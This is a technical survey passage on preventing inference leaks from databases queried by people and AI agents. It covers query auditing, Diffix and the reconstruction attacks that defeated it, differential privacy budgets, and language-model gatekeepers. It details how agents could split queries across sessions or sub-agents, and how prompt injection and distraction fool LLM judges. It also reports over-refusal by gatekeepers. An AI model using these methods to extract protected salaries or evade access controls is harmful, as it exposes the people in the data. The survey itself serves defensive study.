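An analyst who has opened two companies' files can no longer write to either company's files. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, argued that this made the model too restrictive to be practical, and that the problem came from not distinguishing a person from the programs that run for them. In Sandhu's version, an analyst could use one session to read and write only the bank's files and another for the oil company's.

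The grouping by industry has also drawn criticism, because competition does not divide companies into separate groups. A supermarket may compete with both a bank and a chain of petrol stations, even though the bank and the petrol stations do not compete with each other. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* credits Lin with finding this major flaw in the original proof in 1989.

The Chinese Wall needs no algebra, and it works well when someone can say in advance which datasets are dangerous to combine. The payroll table belongs to a single organisation, so the rule would allow every query on it. The hospital could mark the women's total as conflicting with the total for the women plus the cardiologist, but it would need a similar entry for every other pair of groups that differ by one person. Brewer and Nash let everyone read disguised data about companies, and they leave aside the problem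 of inferring which company it came from.

### Who counts as one asker

Any control based on query history needs a rule for whose queries to check together. If the hospital keeps a separate history for each employee, one analyst can ask for the women's total and another for the total of the women and the cardiologist. Neither history contains both queries, so the auditor answers both, and the analysts can subtract one total from the other to find the cardiologist's figure. Adam and Wortmann considered it infeasible to account for such collusion, which was one of their main reasons for doubting that auditing would work in practice.

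The safest response is to keep one query history for all users. Then no group of users can learn more together than the auditor would allow a single user. But all users share the same 99 independent sums, so an analyst may be refused because of a query someone else made last year. The refusal also hints at what that query was, although it doesn't expose anyone's salary.

A shared history lets one user block other users' queries, by accident or on purpose. For example, anyone who asks first about the women and the cardiologist blocks the pay-gap report. The hospital can protect its regular reports by entering their rows in the history before it opens the table to queries. The auditor would then refuse queries that conflict with those reports, but whether it answers other queries would still depend on who asked first.

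Brewer and Nash insist that the history must follow the human user. If it followed each combination of user and program, a user could open two competitors' files simply by using a different program for each. AI agents make this much easier, because a user can start a new session in seconds and an agent can divide its work among sub-agents. Suppose one program sends the women's total to the database and another sends the total for the women and the cardiologist. Whether the auditor notices depends on how the hospital keeps its histories:

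| One history for each | One user, two sessions of the same agent | One user, two sub-agents with their own accounts | Two users of the same agent, who compare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| Database account | Refused | Leaks | Refused |
| Human user | Refused | Refused | Leaks |
| Payroll table | Refused | Refused | Refused |

At a minimum, the hospital should therefore keep a history for each human user that covers every session and sub-agent working for them. If an agent's memory can carry a total from one user's session into another's, the hospital should treat all users who share that memory as a single user. It should also add totals from published reports to every user's history, because anyone can combine them with the answers they receive.

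In general, people and programs that can pass answers to one another count as one asker. An outside company with access to the table normally counts as one asker, since the hospital can't see what the company's employees share. The same reasoning applies to staffing. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm advising five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. Five agents could replace those analysts only if no person or program received answers from more than one agent.

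The database can keep such a history only if it can identify who is behind each query. The connecting programs that Ma and colleagues studied typically log in with one stored credential, so queries from all of a program's users would go into a single history. Someone who uses two of these programs with different credentials would have their queries split between two histories, and could ask for one of the payroll totals through each program.

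## Noisy answers and privacy budgets

A database can also answer every query but add a small random error to each answer. Subtracting one payroll total from the other then gives the cardiologist's salary plus two random errors, which may be enough to hide it. But the errors tend to cancel when someone averages many answers, and an agent can easily repeat a query thousands of times.

### Noise that stays the same

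Diffix was a commercial system marketed as solving this problem without limiting the number of queries. The startup Aircloak developed it with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. It sat between the analyst and the database, accepted a restricted form of SQL, and returned slightly inaccurate statistics. The slide deck *Diffix* (Francis, Munz and Probst Eide, 2017) offered customers a legal advantage, because anonymised data is not personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation and a company would not have to protect it.

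*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) explains how Diffix added noise to counts. For each condition in a query, it added two random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One depended only on the text of the condition, such as `sex = 'M'`. The other also depended on exactly which people the whole query selected. Diffix calculated both numbers from these inputs and a secret value, so the same query always received the same noise.

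Suppose an agent counts the male union members in the payroll table, and the true answer is 20. The query has two conditions, so Diffix adds four random numbers, whose sum has a standard deviation of 2. If the sum is 3, the agent gets 23 every time it asks, so averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the noise.

An agent might reword a query to get new noise. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) notes that Diffix restricted SQL, especially mathematical operators, to make this harder. Diffix also withheld results for very small groups. The minimum size averaged four people but varied from group to group, so a missing result didn't reveal exactly how many people the group contained.

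### Solving thousands of inexact equations

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors cannot protect a table from someone who may ask enough counting queries. Suppose each of n people has a secret yes-or-no value, such as union membership. The attacker knows enough about the people to choose groups of them, and asks how many in each group have a "yes". Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, state two versions of the result, in which every answer is within αn of the truth:

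- If the attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ queries, they can recover all but 4αn of the values.
- If the attacker asks about randomly chosen groups, a number of queries proportional to n is enough. With high probability, they can recover all but a number of values proportional to α²n².

For the 100 staff in the payroll table, the first version recovers at least 80 values even when each answer is off by up to five people. But it needs 2¹⁰⁰ queries, which nobody could run. The second version is practical but works only if the errors are well below √n, which is 10 for this table.

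Each answer gives the attacker an equation. If the database reports 1.8 union members among Alice, Ben and Carla, their three values add up to roughly 1.8. The attacker looks for a set of values that fits all the equations.

A badly wrong set of values won't fit the noisy answers. Suppose a guess is wrong about 36 people, half of them in each direction. In a random group, many of the mistakes cancel, but the guess will typically still miss the true count by about 3. If the noise is smaller than that, the guess won't match some of the answers. For a guess that is wrong about d people, the typical gap is half the square root of d, so the attack can tolerate noise of roughly the square root of n.

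Because checking every possible table would take too long, the attacker allows each value to be any number between 0 and 1. This turns the search into a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. The attacker then rounds the solution to get a yes or no for each person.

The result does not cover some queries, such as simple histograms, which need much less noise. Stopping reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. A system could defeat this attack by answering from a random half of its records, but it might still expose everyone in that half.

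### Recovering 455 loan records

Diffix seemed well protected against this attack, because listing the members of a random group takes many conditions, and each condition adds noise. Cohen and Nissim found a way to select a random-looking group with only one condition. They multiplied each client's ID number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and selected clients by one digit of the result. By changing the prime, the power, the digit and the rule for selecting it, they obtained 3,500 different groups.

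They tried this in a contest that Aircloak ran from December 2017 to May 2018, with prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Their target was a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client IDs and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status. They attacked four ranges of IDs, containing 455 records in total, with 3,500 queries for each range. Diffix's noise had a standard deviation of 4.

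During the contest, Cohen and Nissim's accuracy was 100% for two ranges, 95.4% for a third and 75.4% for the last, where some queries needed more numerical precision than Diffix seemed to support. Without those queries, accuracy in the last range was 100%. When they later reanalysed the answers, they recovered all 455 values correctly.

They also simulated noise of the same magnitude on a table of 100 people, the size of the payroll table. On average, 1,150 queries recovered more than 95% of the values and 2,050 recovered more than 99%. At one query a second, an agent could send 2,050 queries in about 34 minutes. A laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds.

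### Using the noise as evidence

Gadotti and colleagues needed far fewer queries to learn one person's secret. Part of Diffix's noise depended on which people a query selected, so comparing the noise in two answers could show whether the queries had selected the same people.

Suppose only one of the hospital's dozen cardiologists, the senior one, is 63, and an agent wants to know whether he belongs to the union. The agent counts the cardiologists who are not members, then counts them again with the condition `age <> 63` added. If he is a member, both queries select the same people, because neither includes him. If he isn't, only the first query includes him.

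The agent repeats this pair of queries, each time adding a different condition to both, such as `age <> 15`, that excludes nobody but adds noise. If both queries select the same people, the added noise is the same in both and cancels when the agent subtracts one answer from the other, so the difference stays nearly constant from pair to pair. If the groups differ, so does the added noise, and the difference varies widely. The agent can conclude from a steady difference that the cardiologist is a union member.

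The attack worked on four datasets, ranging from 690 credit applications to 2 million synthetic phone users. Gadotti and colleagues tested it on their own copy of Diffix's published mechanism, not the product itself, and assumed that the attacker knew between 6 and 40 facts about each person. The attack first identified vulnerable people, then inferred their secret values correctly in 91.3% to 97.1% of cases, depending on the dataset, with a median of 304 queries per person. Another version targeted 55.4% of people with 91.7% accuracy and never needed more than 32 queries.

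Gadotti and colleagues replaced the secret values in one dataset with random ones, and the attack worked about as well. These results therefore don't depend on secrets that are easy to guess from other facts.

Aircloak had acknowledged an earlier version of the attack, which was correct about 64% to 69% of the time on the same datasets, but argued that real data rarely met the conditions for it. Gadotti and colleagues disagreed, and the later version of the attack checks whether those conditions hold.

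### What became of Diffix

In response to Cohen and Nissim's attack, Aircloak stopped analysts from applying mathematical functions to columns such as client ID, where most values belong to one person. In 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around this restriction in a table of taxi rides by using the latitude of each pickup, which the rule did not cover. They recovered with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by card or cash. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) report in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* that Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions. They doubt that such a cycle of attacks and repairs has to end.

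Other restrictions targeted the pointless conditions. *Specification of Diffix Dogwood* (Francis, 2021) describes a rule that let an analyst exclude a value only if it was among the 200 most common in its column and belonged to at least ten people. The rule blocks `age <> 15`, but it would also stop an honest analyst from excluding a rare job title.

In *Diffix Elm*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that Diffix was never widely used, which they blame on the difficulty of installing, approving and using it, including its limits on SQL. Development moved from Aircloak to Open Diffix, a project that the Max Planck Institute supports. The project's simplified version, Elm, still allows unlimited queries but returns only counts. The hospital could use it to count the women and men in each pay band, but not to total their salaries. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Ideas and Resources*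 lists Diffix's PostgreSQL extension as inactive. Open Diffix has also released a tool that creates synthetic data using the same kind of repeatable noise, according to MPI-SWS's *Francis' group releases SynDiffix, the world's most accurate synthetic data generator*.

Francis and colleagues accept that Elm protects less well than differential privacy against attackers with certain very rare kinds of prior knowledge. They say that in return it needs no limit on queries and gives more useful answers in most cases.

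### A guarantee about one person

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that answers barely depend on whether any one person is in the data. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that it came from work on statistics, where privacy is hard to protect even if an organisation fully controls who can access data, where it flows and what people use it for.

A randomised method M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if

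Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) ∈ S]

for any two tables A and B that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible answers. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding the cardiologist to the payroll table can make any answer at most 1.65 times as likely. Removing him has the same limit.

The guarantee holds whatever the asker already knows, whereas the probabilistic auditor depends on an assumed distribution of salaries. But the guarantee doesn't prevent conclusions that anyone could draw without the cardiologist's data. If a published pay scale sets every senior cardiologist's salary at 88k, adding noise to the payroll system's answers can't hide his.

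Differential privacy also has a rule for combining answers, called composition. If one answer has parameter ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε₁ + ε₂. The rule holds even if an agent chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. A data owner can therefore set a privacy budget, which caps the total ε. *Database Access Control & Privacy* (Chaudhuri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy, 2011) describes a system that subtracts each query's ε from the budget and accepts queries only while enough remains.

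### Four totals from the payroll table

To add the right amount of noise to a sum, the hospital must first limit how much one person can affect it. Suppose it caps salaries at 150k, so anyone who earns more counts as earning 150k. It should choose the cap without looking at the salaries, because the cap could otherwise reveal something about them.

A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest effect one person can have, divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, that is 150k / 0.5 = 300k. The standard error is √2 times the scale, or about 424k, which is 7% of the total for all staff. The payroll subtraction then looks like this:

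| Result | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of all 100 staff | 6,220k | 424k |
| Pay of all staff except the cardiologist over 60 | 6,132k | 424k |
| Difference between the two | 88k | 600k |
| Difference between averages of 10,000 answers to each query | 88k | 6k |

A single pair of noisy answers doesn't reveal the cardiologist's salary. The agent might get totals of 5,900k for all staff and 6,500k for everyone except him, which would suggest that he earns minus 600k. But if the database draws new noise each time and has no privacy budget, the agent can repeat each query 10,000 times and average the answers to find his salary to within a few thousand.

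With a total budget of 2, the hospital can answer four queries at ε = 0.5. An asker would learn more by spending the whole budget on one query about cardiologists over 60, which would reduce the standard error of the noise to 106k. The answer would still reveal little about a salary that must lie between 0 and 150k.

The noise also makes the hospital's pay-gap report unreliable. Women earn 60k on average and men 64k. If the head counts are public, noisy totals for the two groups estimate the 4k gap with a standard error of about 12k, so the report might easily show that women earn more. The two totals together use only 0.5 of the budget, because each person appears in only one of them, but using the whole budget on the report would still leave a standard error of about 3k.

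The same noise would have little effect on the gap in a larger organisation. With 10,000 staff in the same proportions, the standard error of the gap at ε = 0.5 would be only about 0.12k. Counts also need much less noise than sums, because one person can change a count by at most 1. At ε = 0.5, the standard error of a count is about 2.8 people.

A budget also stops the reconstruction attack. If the hospital divided a budget of 2 equally among 2,050 counting queries, each answer would have a standard error of about 1,450 people, though the table holds only 100. More refined accounting methods need less noise for a long series of queries, but they allow a small probability, called δ (delta), that the guarantee fails.

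### Budgets in cloud databases

Snowflake, BigQuery and AWS Clean Rooms all offer differential privacy with budgets. The data owner sets a budget, queries use it up, and the service refuses queries when too little remains. The amount of noise in each answer also depends on how much of the budget the query uses, unlike with the AWS access budget, which only counts analyses.

Snowflake and AWS can refill a budget at regular intervals. This is convenient for a weekly dashboard, but it weakens the guarantee if the data stays the same. Suppose the hospital's budget is 2 and refills every month. Over a year, the total reaches 24, and e²⁴ is about 26 billion, so the mathematical guarantee means little. An analyst could use each month's budget for one query about cardiologists over 60 and average the 12 answers. The standard error would fall from 106k to about 31k, which is small enough for a fairly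 good guess at the salary. A refill is easier to justify when new data replaces the old, as in a table that holds only the current month's sales.

### Who owns an agent's budget

The hospital should assign a single budget to people and programs that can pass answers to one another, just as it should keep a single query history for them. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a separate limit for each user, which would let ten users with a budget of 2 each use a total of 20 on the same salaries.

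But with one shared budget, a single agent can use up everyone's queries. Agents easily waste budget investigating strange results caused by noise. An agent that gets 5,900k for all staff and 6,500k for 99 of them may conclude that its filter is faulty and run both queries again. That would use up the whole budget of 2 without finding any mistake. The hospital should tell the agent how large the noise is and how much budget remains. It can also store each noisy answer and return it when someone repeats the query, which uses no budget because it reveals nothing new.

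The agent should not track its own privacy budget, since a prompt injection could make it ignore the limit. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a system in which a language model in the cloud plans tasks and a local program limits which details the model receives. Each disclosed field uses part of a budget. Across 60 tasks, four models used between 58% and 62% of it on average, and no protected object exceeded its limit. The similar figures suggest that the local program's rules, rather than the choice of model, determined how much of the budget was used. However, this budget counts disclosed fields and does not measure what someone could deduce from them, so it would not provide the guarantee of differential privacy.

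In *AVEC* (2025), a program on the user's device sets a separate ε for each query it sends to a remote language model, based on factors such as the query's sensitivity and the session's length. This ε cannot exceed the user's remaining privacy budget, and queries that the device can answer alone use none of that budget. As written, the formula gives more sensitive queries a larger ε, and therefore less noise, so a designer would need to check that the sensitivity score has the intended effect.

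An agent also needs a plan for when its privacy budget runs out. If it tries another route to the data, the limit achieves little. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) proposes a strict rule for an agent that uses private data to write new prompts for itself. The designer fixes the number of private calls in advance, and every call counts, including retries. When the agent reaches the limit, it stops and uses a public default prompt for anything unfinished. In one example, four prompts with up to eight attempts each, at ε = 0.025 per attempt, use at most 0.8 of the privacy budget, excluding what is used to choose between them. These figures were calculated, not measured on a running agent.

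For a payroll agent, the equivalent default might be last year's published report. The decision to stop must depend only on how much of the privacy budget has been used and on the noisy answers already given. Otherwise, stopping could leak information, as refusals did in query auditing.

An agent can make a budget last longer by calculating some figures from answers it already has. For example, it can add the noisy totals for women and men instead of asking for the total for all staff. The result has a larger error, 600k instead of 424k, but uses no more of the budget. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests a related approach, which adds noise to the underlying values instead of to every value separately. With a total budget of about 0.62 and one type of noise, this reduced errors in assigning risk classes from 11.5% to 5.4%. With a budget of 12.5, both methods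 had error rates below 1%.

Lahjouji and Colaco describe another option, in which the analyst states how accurate an answer must be and the system uses as little of the privacy budget as it can to achieve that accuracy. If a manager needs the total pay bill only to within a standard error of 10%, the query uses about 0.34 units of the budget instead of 0.5, so the hospital could answer five such queries instead of four. But they caution that differential privacy and similar methods were designed for single releases of data, whereas an agent works with live data over many steps.

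### Why exact lookups need another route

No privacy budget makes differential privacy suitable for the payroll clerk, who has to pay the cardiologist exactly 88k. The clerk needs an answer that depends entirely on the cardiologist's record, but differential privacy requires the answer to be almost the same without that record. At ε = 0.5, the clerk would get the cardiologist's salary with a standard error of 424k. Raising ε enough to make the error negligible would remove the protection.

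Chaudhuri and colleagues propose offering both exact and noisy access in one database. Ordinary permissions determine which records a user can read exactly. For the rest, the user can query "noisy views", which return only statistics with added noise. In their example, employees can see their own records exactly and a noisy average salary for the organisation. A single query can use both kinds of access, and the database adds noise only to the part that comes from records the user isn't allowed to read.

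The guarantee then covers only what the user's permissions don't already reveal. Someone who may read the records of all employees earning more than 100,000 can infer that everyone else earns 100,000 or less, however much noise is added to other answers.

An agent for the payroll office could therefore have two tools, one for exact lookups with the clerk's permissions and one for noisy statistics. A pay analyst's agent should have only the noisy tool. If it could also get exact totals through an older reporting system, it could run the original subtraction there without using any of its privacy budget.

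## Language models as judges of query sequences

Adding noise makes exact lookups useless, and Chin and Ozsoyoglu's auditor covers only sums. A newer approach is to write the restrictions in ordinary language and have a language model decide whether the next answer, combined with the earlier ones, would break them. The model can handle lookups, lists and totals. In *SafeNLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this.

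### What the gatekeeper sees

The SafeNLIDB model receives the database's table and column names, the restrictions, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. It refuses if it judges that an answer would break a restriction, and otherwise writes the SQL.

In Liu and colleagues' main example, a school forbids access to the names or ID numbers of students with learning disabilities. A user asks for the names of all students, then for the names of those without a disability. Anyone who appears only in the first list has a disability.

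The hospital's restriction could be "Do not disclose any individual's salary". If an agent has already asked for the women's total pay, the gatekeeper should refuse a query for the combined total of the women and the cardiologists over 60. But the gatekeeper doesn't have access to the data or earlier query results, so it can't check how many cardiologists are over 60. If there were 12, the two totals would reveal only their combined pay. The gatekeeper has to guess from the wording, whereas a formal auditor works out exactly who is in each group.

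### Training on invented leaks

Examples of conversations that leak data are scarce, and experts charge a lot to write them, so Liu and colleagues used Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, to generate examples for 2,000 artificial databases. For each database, the model chose something sensitive and wrote a restriction to protect it. It then wrote sets of queries that break the restriction, following descriptions of known attack patterns, and turned each query into a question.

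The training data also needed safe conversations. Some combine ordinary questions with an unrelated restriction. Others start from an attack and replace a crucial query so the attack no longer works. The model therefore can't succeed by refusing every conversation that mentions a sensitive column. The data contains 28,883 samples in total, each with one to three questions.

Each sample also includes written reasoning about safety and about the SQL. In one sample, clinicians' email addresses are confidential. The user asks for the name of the clinician with the longest user name, then for the email address of the clinician with the longest user name. According to the safety reasoning, the conversation is unsafe because both questions refer to the same person and the answer would contain a protected address.

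The model then reasons through the SQL and writes a query even if its verdict is "unsafe". Liu and colleagues trained it to do this because they found that it learned SQL poorly from safe conversations alone. In use, a simple rule outside the model can withhold the query when the verdict is "unsafe".

### Preference training

Liu and colleagues first trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate these samples. Each model then wrote eight answers to every training question. A program compared the safety verdicts with the correct labels and ran the SQL to check the result. It paired answers that were right on both counts with answers that contained a mistake, which gave about 3,600 pairs for Llama3-8B.

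The next stage, a form of direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer in each pair more likely. For a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂ to the same input x, training reduces

−log σ(β[R(y₁) − R(y₂)]), where R(y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this stage. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how much a change in probability counts. At the start, both values of R are 0 and the expression equals 0.69. If the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the expression falls to 0.63.

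An answer can have correct SQL but the wrong safety verdict. Ordinary preference training would make the whole answer less likely, including its sound SQL reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the correct part of the worse answer with the corresponding part of the better one, so that the two differ only where one of them is wrong.

### Two tests and a home advantage

Liu and colleagues used two tests. SecureSQL, which Song and colleagues published in 2024, has 932 samples, most with a single question. Its attacks include direct requests, inference and the use of prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues built the other test, ShieldSQL, which has 540 samples with about two questions each on average. It covers nine kinds of attack, shown here with the share of each that two models caught:

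| Attack in ShieldSQL | Example from the school database | GPT-4o | Trained Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Ask for names and disabilities together | 86.7% | 97.8% |
| Complement query | List all students, then those without a disability | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Progressive targeting | List disabilities by exam rank, then ask who came tenth | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Extreme-value ordering | Ask who has the lowest score among disabled students, then ask for that student's disability | 93.3% | 96.7% |
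| Boundary probing | Ask for the disabilities of students 1 to 9, then 1 to 10 | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| Brute-force enumeration | Ask about student 3, then student 4, and so on | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| Aggregation inference | Work out one student's ID from totals and averages | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Attention redirection | Put unrelated questions between the steps of an attack | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Prompt injection | Tell the model that the restriction has changed | 57.6% | 81.8% |

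Aggregation inference works like the payroll subtraction. In the school example, the user gets the sum and count of disabled students' ID numbers, then the average ID of all but the lowest-scoring student. Multiplying that average by one less than the count and subtracting the result from the sum gives the lowest-scoring student's ID.

The trained model correctly judged 84.6% of all ShieldSQL conversations, including safe ones, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. The results for individual attack types are less certain because the groups are small. The percentages imply that ShieldSQL contains 30 cases of aggregation inference, of which the trained model caught 24, the untrained Llama3-8B 16, and GPT-4o 15.

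The comparison also favours the trained model because ShieldSQL and the model's training data came from the same pipeline. Llama3-70B generated both using the same attack patterns, and four computer science students then removed faulty samples from ShieldSQL. The trained model had seen thousands of such conversations, while GPT-4o had one example in its prompt. The 84.6% therefore mainly measures how well the model learned these patterns, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks absent from its training data.

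SecureSQL gives a fairer comparison. On that dataset, the trained model's score fell to 64.4%, against 60.2% for GPT-4o. The trained model caught only 45.0% of the direct requests, although it had caught nearly all of those in ShieldSQL, while GPT-4o caught 88.2%. However, the trained model accepted 79.1% of the safe questions, and GPT-4o accepted fewer than half. Because the models make such different mistakes, the four-point lead doesn't show which would be better at controlling access.

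Both the written reasoning and the preference training helped. Llama3-8B scored 75.6% on ShieldSQL and 57.8% on SecureSQL with imitation alone, and 68.1% and 56.8% with preference training but without the written reasoning.

Neither test resembles a long agent session, in which an agent may send dozens of queries and a total returned by the third may become dangerous only when combined with the result of the fortieth. Liu and colleagues found that most models judged less accurately as conversations grew longer, though their own model held up better.

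### The price of false refusals

A gatekeeper can catch nearly every attack by refusing nearly everything. Liu and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a second language model reviews the SQL before the database runs it. They gave this reviewer the correct SQL for each question, which a real system wouldn't have. These are some of the results on ShieldSQL:

| Gatekeeper | Aggregation attacks caught | Safe conversations accepted | Correct overall |
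|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 90.7% | 79.1% |
| Trained Llama3-8B | 80.0% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging the question | 20.0% | 92.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reviewing correct SQL | 92.0% | 9.8% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-70B, reviewing correct SQL | 66.7% | 25.7% | 46.1% |

The same untrained Qwen model was lax when it judged questions and refused almost everything when it reviewed SQL. As a reviewer, it scored worse overall than a program that refuses every conversation, which would get about 54% because slightly more than half of the samples are unsafe. A larger reviewer, Llama3-70B, still rejected about three-quarters of the safe conversations.

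False refusals matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer than in a test. Suppose the hospital's agent has 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are aggregation attacks, and the trained model performs as it did on ShieldSQL. It would catch 8 of the attacks and refuse about 155 harmless conversations. Only about one refusal in 20 would involve a real attack, so staff would soon ignore the warnings or look for a way around them.

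A gatekeeper that writes the SQL can also fail an honest user by accepting the question but returning the wrong data. The trained Llama3-8B produced the right result for only 33.9% of the safe questions in ShieldSQL, compared with 26.9% for the untrained model.

### Do models respect database roles?

Role permissions should be easier to apply than a rule about inference, because each request can be checked on its own. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) adds permissions to two standard collections of text-to-SQL questions, Spider and the harder BIRD. Each database has four roles, ranging from one with full access to one that can see only a few harmless tables and columns. A program checks whether each role may see the data a question needs, which gives a correct answer to compare with the model's decision.

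They scored refusals with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of refusals that were justified, with recall, the share of forbidden requests that the model refused:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When GPT-4o-mini decided on access and wrote the SQL in a single step, its F1 was 0.797 on Spider and 0.701 on BIRD. Having one copy write the SQL and another check it against the permissions raised these scores to 0.877 and 0.852. This separation helped all four models tested, but the GPT-4o-mini checker still let through about 14% of the forbidden requests on Spider.

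A version of Mistral-7B trained on Spider also did better on new Spider questions, where it scored 0.933, than on BIRD, where it scored 0.663. Longer permission lists caused more mistakes. On BIRD, the F1 of the GPT-4o-mini pair fell from 0.90 with short lists to 0.69 with long ones, and a real company's list may be even longer.

Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested newer models on 21,502 question-role pairs across 53 databases. OpenAI's GPT-5 violated the role's permissions in 2.6% of cases on Spider, 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, which imitates business databases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%, respectively. Violations became more common as questions required joining more tables.

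Leaving forbidden columns out of the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's violation rate on BIRD from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model often answered from permitted columns that didn't fit the question when it should have refused. It also guessed the names of hidden columns about twice as often as it had used those columns when they were visible.

Fei and Yang trained a model called Llama3-SQLCoder-8B to refuse forbidden requests. Its violation rate on Spider fell from about 50% to 6%, but it wrongly refused permitted requests in about 20% of all cases, up from none before the training.

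A database can enforce these permissions without relying on a language model's judgement. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a way to enforce such permissions earlier, while the model writes the SQL. Of the methods tested, only this one reduced leakage of forbidden columns to zero for every open-source model on both main benchmarks. An alternative that let the model retry up to three times also reached zero in one case, but mostly by refusing.

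The hospital should therefore use ordinary code to check roles and columns. A language model is more useful where nobody can write the rule as a list of columns. Klisura and colleagues judge each query separately, and Fei and Yang leave deduction out of their test, so neither study shows whether a model would catch the payroll subtraction.

### Harmless answers from several agents

Suppose one agent answers questions about payroll totals and another answers questions about the staff directory. The payroll agent gives one total for all women and another for all women plus all cardiologists over 60. The directory agent confirms that only one cardiologist is over 60. A user can then subtract the first total from the second to get his salary, although neither agent has a record of what the other disclosed.

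*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* tests this kind of leak in 119 invented scenarios. In one, the defending agents' tables link customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to insurance claims. Combining the tables reveals that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggests that he is monitoring himself for a heart condition, although he has not been diagnosed with one.

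The attacker is another language model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers give it a correct plan, so the test measures whether the defenders stop the attack, not whether the attacker can devise it. Each scenario also has a harmless task that requires answers from several agents. The table shows how often the attacker failed to find the secret and how often the harmless task succeeded, with two of the three defending models:

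| Defence | Qwen3-32B: attacks stopped | Qwen3-32B: harmless tasks completed | GPT-5: attacks stopped | GPT-5: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| The same, with past queries | 29.8% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Estimating what the asker knows | 88.8% | 57.1% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
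| Several votes by one agent | 97.1% | 57.4% | 81.1% | 65.6% |
| Shared history and a vote by all agents | 86.5% | 70.2% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

In the first row, harmless tasks failed at exactly the same rate as attacks, so the 31.1% figure is no evidence that the Qwen defenders could tell the two apart. Some attacks probably failed only because an agent made a mistake.

A record of past queries raised GPT-5's success at stopping attacks from 75.9% to 92.1%, but Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with it. Qwen improved greatly when it had to estimate what the asker already knew and might want to find out, but it also blocked more harmless tasks.

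In the shared defence, the agents pool their records of questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply. This resembles keeping one query history for the whole payroll table. The shared defence gave the best balance with the third model, Google's Gemini-2.5-pro, which stopped 89.9% of attacks and completed 69.7% of harmless tasks. It did both in the same scenario 61.8% of the time, the highest rate for any combination of model and defence.

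### A learned judge beside a formal auditor

Current models may well make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, since GPT-5 already used past queries much better than Qwen3-32B did. Fei and Yang published their results in July 2026 but tested only models from 2025 or earlier. There appear to be no published results for 2026 models on SecureSQL, ShieldSQL or the 119 scenarios. Lahjouji and Colaco also found no test that follows an agent across databases, documents, memory and other agents under a single privacy policy.

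A language model's main advantage over a formal auditor is its general knowledge. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who may not see salaries but may see hourly wages and hours worked, which can be multiplied to give the salary. An auditor for sums would miss this unless somebody had specified how the columns are related, but a language model may infer it. It may also infer that a doctor's grade and years of service reveal his pay if the hospital follows a published pay scale.

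The formal auditor's advantage is that its guarantee holds however many times an attacker tries. A gatekeeper that catches 80% of attacks leaves an attacker free to try again. An agent can write five versions of an attack in seconds, and if each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time.

An attacker can also mislead a language model with text. The trained Llama3-8B missed 18% of prompt injections and 36% of attacks hidden among unrelated questions. Neither unrelated queries nor a false claim that the restriction has changed affects the formal auditor's calculation.

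Like a simulatable auditor, SafeNLIDB can't reveal the protected data through its refusals, because it never reads the data or the query results. If the hospital let the gatekeeper see the results, the gatekeeper could judge group sizes better, but its refusals might then reveal protected data.

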